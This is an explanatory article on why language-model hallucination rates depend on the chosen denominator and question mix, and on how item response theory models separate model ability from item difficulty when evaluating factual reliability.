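# Measuring the factual reliability of language models with item response theory

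## Why a hallucination rate depends on the questions asked

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It can answer factual questions fluently, but some of its answers are false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. To measure how often a model hallucinates, developers and independent testers ask it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and compare its answers with known correct ones. They publish the result as a percentage, usually called the hallucination rate.

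A hallucination rate depends on the questions as well as on the model. A model that is almost never wrong about capital cities may be wrong most of the time about the details of an obscure medical guideline, so a low rate can come from a reliable model or from an easy test. Schools have long had the same problem when comparing pupils who sat different exams. The standard approach in educational testing is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same table of answers. IRT calls a question together with its reference answer an item, and whoever answers the items a respondent, which here is a language model in a fixed configuration.

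### What a short-answer benchmark records

A short-answer factual benchmark consists of questions with one brief correct answer, such as a date, a name or a number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, for which the reference answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the responses. It marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the tested model is not certain of the value as not attempted. Without the partial grade, which matters little for most purposes, there are three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained, where abstaining means declining to answer in any form.

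Grading produces a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. The hallucination rate reduces each row to one number, which doesn't show which items the model got wrong, whether those items were also hard for other models, or how often the model declined to answer.

### Three rates from the same answers

Testers divide the number of wrong answers by at least three different totals. Dividing by all the questions asked gives the error rate. Dividing by the questions the model attempted gives the share of its answers that are wrong. Dividing by all the responses that were not correct (wrong answers plus abstentions) gives the share in which the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

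Suppose that models X and Y each take the same 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong / all | Wrong / attempted | Wrong / non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 25% | 14% |

X and Y have the same error rate. X looks twice as reliable as Y when errors are divided by attempted questions, but Y looks more than twice as reliable as X when they are divided by non-correct responses. The answers are the same in every column, so the ranking depends only on the denominator.

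Each denominator suits a different purpose. Attempted questions are the right base for estimating the chance that a given answer is wrong. Non-correct responses help show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. The error rate is useful for counting false statements over a whole workload. All of them can reward abstention, though. A model that abstains on every question has an error rate of zero and a perfect score over non-correct responses, and its rate over attempted questions is undefined.

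### The effect of the question mix

Even with a fixed denominator, a model's error rate depends on the question mix, meaning the proportion of easy and hard questions. Take a model that errs on 5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. On a test with 90% easy and 10% hard questions, its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. On a test with 20% easy and 80% hard questions, it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%, almost five times as high for the same model. The question mix in real use need not resemble that of any benchmark.

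Hallucination rates mislead most when people compare rates from different tests. Suppose a second model gets 10% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones wrong, which makes it worse than the first model on both kinds. If its developer tests it on the easy mix, its error rate is 16.5%, and it looks three times as reliable as the first model does on the hard mix.

Actual benchmarks differ this much in what they ask. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the leading model reached 92.4%. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the best score on it at 68%, achieved by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra was second with 64%. Both models score 78% on the half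 of the questions that test reasoning, but on the half that test knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The four-point gap between them would therefore disappear on a test of reasoning alone and double on a test of knowledge alone.

### AA-Omniscience, a test built to be hard

AA-Omniscience, also from Artificial Analysis, is a useful real example because its makers publish several scores side by side and have changed the questions once. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They had an automated agent write questions from authoritative publications, then revise or discard those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text.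 To keep the set difficult, they tried each question on models from many leading AI companies and used the results to choose which ones to keep. Models take the test without a search tool or documents, and are told to answer only if they are confident.

Filtering out questions that current models find easy raises error rates without revealing anything new about the models. The level of the launch scores therefore reflects the difficulty cutoff used in 2025 as much as it reflects the models. Jackson and colleagues warn that their sorting of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold for "question sets of different difficulty". They also ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the scores barely moved, so they use a single pass. This is good evidence that the scores are stable on the same 6,000 questions, but not that they would be similar on a different 6,000.

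The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions neither raise nor lower it. Artificial Analysis first named it the Omniscience Index and now calls it the net score. The company defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partially correct ones.

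At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. These results are old, but they show how the choice of denominator affects rates calculated from real answers. The first two columns below come from Jackson and colleagues, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other two columns are calculated from the first two, and the last leaves out partially correct answers.

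| Model (November 2025) | Correct | Wrong / non-correct | Wrong / all | Wrong / attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at launch because it abstained on most of the questions it did not know the answer to. On the questions it attempted, it was wrong more often than right, and its error rate was the highest of these four models, roughly level with GPT-5's. Abstaining can also earn a high rank on the net score. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and taken fourth place.

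Scores have since risen substantially. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the first version with a net score of 43 and answered 65% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on that page, at 1%. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it failed to get right, which a model can do while knowing very little.

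Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting currently leads the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives it a net score of 67 and 79% correct, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are about 13% of the questions it attempted and about 57% of its non-correct responses. A press release could use any of these three rates. The lowest hallucination rate is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. That model took first place on the benchmark in late October, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) records, before Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, covered it under a headline that called it "the least likely to hallucinate". The 4% rate measures how often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer, but readers of the headline will probably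 think of the chance that a given answer is false.

The 57% and 4% rates are also hard to compare because each covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and these differ between models even on the same benchmark. For Claude Fable 5.2, they are the remaining 21% of the questions, presumably some of the hardest. A model with 40% correct is rated on the other 60%, including many that are easy for stronger models.

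### The same benchmark with different questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which cut it from 6,000 questions to 3,000. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions (those now too easy to distinguish between models) and the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and repaired others that were ambiguous or wrong. Since the set shrank by 3,000 even with the additions, more than 3,000 old questions must have been removed, but Artificial Analysis does not report the total or how many were saturated.

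Most models' scores fell even though no model had changed, because removing easy questions lowers scores. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its error rate is 20% and its net score is 40. If we delete 600 questions that it always gets right, the error rate rises to 1,200 out of 5,400, or 22%, and the net score drops to 33. The error rate over non-correct responses stays at exactly 50% because it doesn't count correct answers. This denominator has the advantage that adding or removing questions a model answers correctly doesn't affect the rate, although replacing one kind of unknown fact with another still can.

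The shift was small. Artificial Analysis reports that net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median of 0.6, so at least half of the models lost 0.6 points or less and a minority must have lost much more. Additions and repairs made at the same time may have offset the removals. The revision is therefore rather weak evidence of how much a question set can matter. It still undermines comparisons over time, and Artificial Analysis advises against comparing the two versions' scores directly. The top score rose from 4.8 to 43 on the first version's questions. The rise from 43 to 67 combines a newer model with a new set of questions, and it is impossible to tell from the two totals alone how much each contributed.

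### The same models on a different benchmark

Much larger differences appear between benchmarks with different designs. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a test of long answers because older tests had become too easy. They cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family without web search on LongFact, whose questions concern well-documented topics. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge picks out individual claims, fetches the cited documents in full where it can, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. The hallucination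 rate is the share of hallucinated claims among those the judge could check, except in programming, where it is the share of responses with at least one invention.

Two models from 2025 have published rates on both tests:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, wrong / non-correct | 81% | 26% |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong / all | 49% | 22% |
| HalluHard, hallucinated / checkable claims | 64.8% | 79.5% |

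The two models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The settings do not match exactly, since GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort on AA-Omniscience and at the default effort, with reasoning on, for HalluHard. The reversal also can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the tests differ in what they allow a model to do.

AA-Omniscience allows a model to decline to answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. HalluHard requires long answers with citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far more on short questions than in long open-ended answers. Caution that helps a model on AA-Omniscience can therefore do little to improve its results on HalluHard.

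HalluHard's headline rate also depends on its mix of questions, because it is a plain average over four domains. Without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning has a rate of 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 has 60.0%. In programming, however, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lower rate, 25.7% against 32.2%. If programming made up more than about 62% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would have the lower overall rate. Configuration matters too. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate falls from 60.0% to 30.2%, so the respondent has to be a model in a fixed configuration.

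Even among questions that a model probably cannot answer, the choice of questions affects the hallucination rate. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about little-known artworks, rarely cited papers, and artworks and papers that they had invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented works and to give false answers about the real ones. A benchmark full of invented works would therefore produce a lower hallucination rate than one full of obscure real ones.

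### What a better measure would have to do

Item response theory replaces the single percentage with an estimate for each model and an estimate for each item. Whether that helps with factual reliability depends on three questions. The first is whether the method can distinguish an able model from an easy test, from a table of answers alone. The second is whether it can put models on one scale when they were tested on different benchmarks, or on different versions of the same one. The third, which matters most to people who use these models, is whether benchmark results can predict how often a model will be wrong about rare facts that no benchmark has covered.

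## How item response theory separates ability from difficulty

### From the total score to the single answer

For the first half of the twentieth century, most testers relied on classical test theory, which deals in total scores. It treats a respondent's observed score X as a true score T plus a random error ε:

X = T + ε

In classical test theory, the true score is the average a respondent would reach over many independent repetitions of the same test, as Sijtsma and Junker explain in *Item Response Theory* (2006). The theory is good at showing how much of a score is due to chance. Running AA-Omniscience ten times was a check of this kind, and the scores barely changed.

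As a measure of ability, though, the true score depends on the test, and the same respondent would have a lower one on a harder test. Item statistics, including measures of difficulty, similarly depend on who takes the test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes the two main ones, facility (the share of respondents who get an item right) and discrimination (the correlation between scores on the item and scores on the whole test). A question with a facility of 90% among this year's models might have had a facility of 20% among the models of 2023. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that nearly all AI benchmarks still have these dependencies because they report an average over items.

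Item response theory models each answer instead of the total score. In 1952 the psychometrician Frederic Lord described the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped function of the respondent's ability, based on the normal distribution. The mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960 and showed that it lets testers estimate abilities and difficulties separately. Allan Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* replaced Lord's curve with the logistic function, which is easier to calculate with and, after rescaling, differs from Lord's curve by less than 0.01 everywhere.

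Researchers applied the method to language technology much later. In 2016 John Lalor and colleagues fitted it to people's answers on a test of textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and used the resulting scale to score software. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to a leaderboard of question-answering systems, treating the systems as the respondents.

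### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives each respondent one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls to 27%, 12% and 5% when ability is one, two and three units below. Plotted against ability, these chances form an S-shaped curve, the item characteristic curve, which climbs from near 0 to near 1. Every item's curve has the same shape, and a harder item's curve lies further to the right.

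A question's b is the ability a model needs for an even chance of answering it correctly. A question about the capital of France would have a very low b, and the coal coke question from AA-Omniscience presumably has a high one. The parameter doesn't show why a question is hard, which may be because the fact is rare in training text or because the question requires a calculation.

Item response theory can assign a probability to a correct answer even when a language model either has or hasn't learned the fact. Birnbaum defined this probability as the chance that a randomly selected respondent of a given ability answers correctly. With language models, testers can also ask the same model the same question many times and count the correct answers. They can't do this with people, who remember the question.

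Take two models with abilities of 1 and 0, and two tests of three questions each. The easy test has difficulties of −2, −1 and 0, and the hard test has difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. On the easy test the stronger model's chances are 95.3%, 88.1% and 73.1%, which average 85.5%. The same calculation gives the other expected scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (θ = 1) | 85.5% | 29.6% |
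| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 70.4% | 14.5% |

The stronger model is better on all six questions. But if its developer uses the hard test and the weaker model's developer uses the easy one, the stronger model's published score is 29.6% and the weaker model's is 70.4%, which makes the weaker model look more than twice as good. Their abilities are still 1 and 0, whichever test each model takes. The example supplied these values in advance, but a real tester must estimate them from a table of right and wrong answers.

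### Why ability and difficulty come apart

The way to do this is to switch from percentages to odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. Under the Rasch model the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is simply θ − b. For two models answering the same item, the difference in log-odds is

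(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

The difficulty cancels, so the difference in log-odds between the two models above is 1 on every item, and the stronger model's odds are always e¹ ≈ 2.72 times the weaker model's. The gap between their chances of answering correctly still depends on difficulty. It is 23 points on the item with b = 0 (73.1% and 50%) but only 7 points on the item with b = 3 (11.9% and 4.7%).

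A tester can't observe the odds directly, but can estimate the difference in ability between the two models by counting the questions that only one of them gets right. Under the Rasch model, the stronger model is expected to be right on e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂) of these questions, whether they are easy or hard. Here the abilities are one unit apart, so the share is 73%. The tester therefore doesn't need to know any difficulties. Two questions can be compared in the same way. Among the models that get exactly one of them right, the share that gets the easier one right depends only on the two difficulties. If these are one unit apart, the share is 73% among weak and strong models alike.

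Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, extended this to the whole table of answers. He showed that testers can estimate the items' parameters without knowing each person's ability, by using the person's total number of correct answers instead.

The total can stand in for the ability because it contains everything that the answers reveal about it. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Write y = 1 for a correct answer, y = 0 for a wrong one, and S for the number of correct answers. If the answers are independent once the ability is given, the probability of a model's whole row in the response matrix is

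P(row) = exp(θS − Σ y·b) / Π (1 + exp(θ − b))

The sum Σ y·b depends on which questions the model got right, but it doesn't contain θ. The only term that contains both θ and the answers is θS. Two models with the same total S on the same questions therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one solved the hardest questions and missed some easy ones.

This holds only for models that took the same items. A model that answers two of three questions correctly has an estimated ability of about −0.2 if it took the easy test and about 2.8 if it took the hard one, though both estimates are very imprecise with so few questions. To convert totals from different tests into abilities, the tester needs the difficulties of all the items on one scale, which requires that the tests have some questions in common or that some models take more than one test.

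Rasch also derived a check on the model. If the model holds, all tables with the same row and column totals are equally likely. An observed table with a pattern that is rare among them is therefore evidence against the model. The tester can run this check without estimating any parameters.

### Items that separate models more or less sharply

All of this relies on items having equally steep curves. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that requirement and gives each item a discrimination a as well as a difficulty:

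P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The curve still passes through 50% at θ = b, and its slope there is a/4. With a = 2, the chance of a correct answer rises from 12% for a model one unit below the item's difficulty to 88% for a model one unit above it. With a = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%.

If a factual question has high discrimination, nearly all models above a certain ability level get it right and nearly all models below that level get it wrong. Low discrimination could mean that success depends on something other than general ability, such as whether the training data included a particular document. It could also mean that the question is badly worded.

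Items in real tests do differ in this respect. Birnbaum cited results from 3,805 people on five tests of English. The correlations between single items and total scores varied at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67.

Letting discrimination vary between items makes the separation much less simple than in the Rasch model. The difference in log-odds between two models becomes a(θ₁ − θ₂), so the item's difficulty still cancels but its discrimination, a, remains. For models with abilities of 1 and 0, the odds ratio is 7.4 on an item with a = 2 and 1.6 on an item with a = 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes this as a unit of ability that changes from item to item.

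As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, the 2PL still predicts that a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. But which of two items is harder can now depend on the model's ability. For example, a model with an ability of −1 has a 5% chance on a steep item (a = 2, b = 0.5) and a 38% chance on a flat one (a = 0.5, b = 0), so the steep item is much harder for it. The flat item is harder for a model with an ability of 2, which has a 95% chance on the steep item and a 73% chance on the flat one.

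The total score is also no longer a sufficient statistic for ability. Birnbaum showed that the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly, Σ a·y, contains all the information about ability. He illustrated this with an extreme test of four items, two with a discrimination of 100 and two with a discrimination of 1. On this test, one correct answer to a high-discrimination item counts for more than correct answers to both low-discrimination items.

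Rankings by ability and by plain accuracy can therefore disagree. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two rankings differ more on benchmarks whose items vary more in discrimination. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) plotted ability against average score on a test of high-school government and politics. Different model families formed separate branches. These branches largely disappeared when the average was weighted by discrimination. According to the paper, this closer match between ability and the weighted average follows from how the 2PL calculates ability, so it is not independent evidence that the families are alike.

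Discriminations should be stable properties of the items if they are used as weights. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested this with translations of the same items. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the rank correlation between an item's discriminations in different languages averaged only about 0.10. The paper concludes that discrimination reflects the wording in each language. Imprecise estimates would also produce low correlations, so wording may not be the whole explanation, but either explanation is a reason not to rely heavily on the weights.

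### Guessing, and questions that strong models miss

In the Rasch model and the 2PL, a very weak model has almost no chance of a correct answer. On a multiple-choice question it can still guess. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a lower asymptote c, the level at which the curve flattens out on the left:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Random guessing among four options would give c = 0.25, though van der Linden reports in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* that estimates from real tests are usually a little lower than this kind of calculation suggests. At θ = b, the chance of a correct answer is now (1 + c)/2, or 62.5% for c = 0.25. On an open question about a date or a quantity, c should be close to zero, but it can be much higher on one with few plausible answers, such as which of two countries won a war.

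The 3PL also gives a correct answer less weight when it was probably luck. With c = 0.25, a correct answer from a model whose ability is two units below the item's difficulty counts about a third as much as it would if c were 0.

The value of the extra parameter depends on the test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 3PL with the 2PL on five benchmarks. The 3PL gave better estimates of both ability and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but the results were mixed on the other four.

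Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling d as well, which makes the four-parameter model (4PL):

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The curve now levels off at d on the right, so even an extremely able respondent has only a probability d of success. In human testing, researchers usually attribute a ceiling below 1 to carelessness, as in *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes*. For a factual question, the cause may also be a wrong reference answer, so the 4PL can help find faulty items. Strong models may also lower the ceiling by abstaining from a question that weaker ones answer, if the scoring counts abstentions as failures.

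Barton and Lord found that the ceiling improved the fit on only two of four data sets and generally left students' ability estimates unchanged. Van der Linden judges that the model never caught on, although Culpepper (2016), in *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, reports renewed interest in it.

The table compares the four models, with σ(x) short for 1 / (1 + e^−x).

| Model | Chance of a correct answer | Chance at θ = b | Slope at θ = b | What determines the ability estimate on a given set of items |
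|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | σ(θ − b) | 50% | 1/4 | Number of correct answers |
| 2PL | σ(a(θ − b)) | 50% | a/4 | Sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)) | (1 + c)/2 | a(1 − c)/4 | The whole pattern of answers |
| 4PL | c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)) | (c + d)/2 | a(d − c)/4 | The whole pattern of answers |

Each additional parameter has to come from the same response matrix, which is a problem when it contains only a few dozen models.

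### A scale without a natural zero or unit

All four formulas contain ability and difficulty only as the difference θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. In the models with a discrimination parameter, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves every probability unchanged. No amount of data can therefore determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the analyst has to choose them.

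Analysts most often set the scale by giving respondents an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Others set the average difficulty to 0, and Rasch suggested using one item as the zero point. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, so analysts only have to choose the zero.

Under the common choice, an ability of 0 means average among the models in the sample. If a tester adds several strong models and fits the data again, the old models' abilities fall even though they haven't changed. For the same reason, testers must link the scales of two separate analyses before comparing abilities between them. An ability of 2 is also not twice an ability of 1. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the scale to degrees Celsius, on which 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

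It is less clear whether a one-unit difference means the same thing all along the scale. Birnbaum pointed out that the shape of any one item's curve is a convention, since an analyst could change it by stretching parts of the ability scale. Once the analyst has chosen a curve for one item, the curves of all the other items are matters of fact.

With language models, unlike with people, a tester can ask every question many times and directly estimate each model's chance of answering it correctly. The tester can then check whether these chances could depend only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose model A does at least as well on question 2 as model B does on question 1, and B does at least as well on question 3 as model C does on question 2. Then A must do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1. If the true chances break this rule, no set of abilities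 and difficulties can produce them by subtraction alone. A benchmark that passes measures a single quantity, but Stanford AIMS Lab warns that it may be the wrong one, such as how much of the benchmark the models have memorised.

### How much one question reveals

An item's information function shows how much the item adds to the precision of an ability estimate. If P is the chance of a correct answer at ability θ and P′ is the slope of the curve there, then

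I(θ) = (P′)² / (P(1 − P))

In the 2PL, an item's information simplifies to a²P(1 − P). It peaks at a²/4 when the item's difficulty equals the language model's ability, and falls as the gap between them grows. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. This value is a lower bound, which the standard error approaches as the test gets longer.

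Under the Rasch model, a question that matches a model's ability provides 0.25 units of information, while one that is three units too easy or too hard provides 0.045. A tester who wants a standard error of 0.3 therefore needs 45 well-matched questions or 246 badly matched ones. Guessing reduces the information from a well-matched question to 0.15 when the guessing parameter c is 0.25 and the discrimination a is 1.

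Under item response theory, the revision of AA-Omniscience would hardly change the ability estimates. Deleting questions that nearly every model gets right lowers the percentages, but those questions carried almost no information about ability. A benchmark also measures some models more precisely than others. A test that suits mid-range models gives little information about the gap between two models that both get 98% of it right.

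### What the models take for granted

The separation of ability from difficulty depends on four assumptions: one dimension, local independence, monotonicity and invariance.

One dimension means that a single number per model is enough to account for its chances of answering each item correctly. A benchmark that mixes law and medicine violates this assumption if some models are better at law and others at medicine. Whether factual reliability is one ability in this sense is an empirical question.

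Local independence means that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. Results across many models can still correlate strongly, because able models tend to get both items right and weak ones tend to get both wrong. With people, the usual worry is that they learn or tire during a test. A language model that gets each question in a fresh session does neither, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the assumption can still fail if two items depend on a shared factor besides ability. If two questions are about the same little-known treaty, for example, a model that has read about it will probably get both right.

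When this happens, the analysis counts the same evidence twice. If a benchmark contained two near-identical versions of every question, the calculated standard errors would shrink by about 30%, although the tester had learned almost nothing new. Jo and Wilson add a problem specific to AI systems, which are sensitive to phrasing and format. The same people or software usually write all of a benchmark's questions, so a model that handles their style badly loses marks throughout, and the analysis underestimates its ability.

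Monotonicity means that a more able model never has a lower chance of answering any item correctly than a less able one. Sijtsma and Junker report that small violations are common in human tests. They describe how the chance of a correct answer can dip at moderate ability when people at that level use a more complicated method that leads to wrong answers, while weaker people guess and are sometimes right. A factual question about a popular misconception could show the same dip if mid-range models have learned the misconception and weaker ones have not.

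Invariance means that an item has the same parameters whichever language models answer it, and that a language model has the same ability whichever items it answers. Rasch considered both indispensable for a well-defined comparison. Testers hope to gain invariance from item response theory, but they get it only if the item response model fits the data. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group of language models than for another group of equal ability, and its difficulty then depends on which language models were in the sample.

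### The objection from equal accuracy

Jo and Wilson object that people who adopt item response theory change the meaning of a result without saying so. With an average score, capability is the share of questions that a language model gets right. Item response theory replaces that share with a quantity defined by a particular statistical model, and two language models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities.

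Li and colleagues report that two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 under the 3PL. Such differences seldom change a whole ranking much. The correlation between accuracy and ability was 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Among more than 3,000 models, 23–31% moved by more than ten places, though ten places is not far in a list of that length. Jo and Wilson's test of seven open models on eight tasks also produced generally consistent rankings.

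Li and colleagues consider the difference a strength, because the model with the higher estimated ability did better on the harder questions. Success on those questions raised its estimate because they were also the more discriminating ones. The 2PL weights a correct answer by the item's discrimination, regardless of its difficulty, and the 3PL gives less weight to correct answers on questions far above a model's level. On a benchmark whose hard questions discriminate poorly, perhaps because many have wrong reference answers, the model that did well on them could get the lower ability estimate.

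Some evidence suggests that the weighting makes rankings more consistent. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande at random into two halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.981 when ranking models by ability and 0.943 when ranking them by accuracy, though on HellaSwag the gain was only 0.002. Between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU, the correlation was 0.738 by ability and 0.504 by accuracy. But as Jo and Wilson argue, a more consistent score may still not be the one a user needs.

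Users of the Rasch model can answer this objection with an argument from Stanford AIMS Lab. In the Rasch model, the total score is sufficient for estimating ability, so two language models with equal accuracy on the same items always get equal ability estimates. Among models in which the chance of success depends only on θ − b, the Rasch model is the only one that makes the total sufficient. Anyone who treats an average score as a complete measure of ability is therefore already assuming the Rasch model, usually without testing it. This argument doesn't apply to someone who reports the average only as the share of one test's questions that a model got right. The Rasch model also still assumes that one number per language model is enough.

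The Rasch model requires items to discriminate about equally well, and judging by Birnbaum's data, they often don't. Some testers treat the model as a standard for good measurement and remove items that don't fit it. Others choose whichever model fits the data and think removing those items throws away information. The Stanford AIMS Lab cautions that almost any set of items, even random noise, will fit after enough deletions.

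When the goal is to measure factual reliability, deleting items also risks overlooking errors that misinform users. Questions about obscure facts that a few models happen to have picked up may well discriminate poorly, so an analyst who insists on the Rasch model might delete them. The 2PL would keep them but give them little weight.

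## Estimating the parameters from a small number of models

Most methods for fitting an IRT model to a response matrix find the abilities and item parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers given those values. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers (P for each correct answer and 1 − P for each wrong one).

Psychometricians developed these methods for exams in which thousands of people answer a few dozen questions. Benchmarks have few models and many questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) analysed 172 language models and 217,268 questions, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 12 models and 41,871 questions. A benchmark can therefore give precise estimates of the models' abilities but poor estimates of each question's difficulty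 and discrimination, because each model answers thousands of questions while each question gets only one answer per model.

The table gives the smallest possible standard errors for various numbers of models when a question's true discrimination is 1. The calculation assumes that the models are independent, that the tester knows the models' abilities, and that these abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the models get the average question (b = 0) right, and about 16% get the hard question (b = 2) right.

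| Models | Difficulty, average question | Difficulty, hard question (Rasch) | Difficulty, hard question (2PL) | Discrimination, average question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With 30 models, the estimated discrimination of an ordinary question can easily fall anywhere between 0 and 2. For the hard question, the 2PL almost doubles the error in the difficulty, because a steep curve and a flatter curve further to the right predict nearly the same answers. Questions about rare facts are mostly hard, so their parameter estimates are the least precise when there are few models.

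### Questions with no finite estimate

A question's difficulty has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate when every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. Suppose three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 all get a question right. The chance of this is 61% if the difficulty is −2, 93% if it is −4, and 99.98% if it is −10. Lowering the difficulty always raises the likelihood, so the estimate falls toward minus infinity. For a question that every model gets wrong, the estimate rises toward plus infinity in the same way.

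Before fitting, testers usually delete questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested 29 models on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and dropped the 85 that every model missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) dropped 1,685 of 20,986 questions because all its generative models gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

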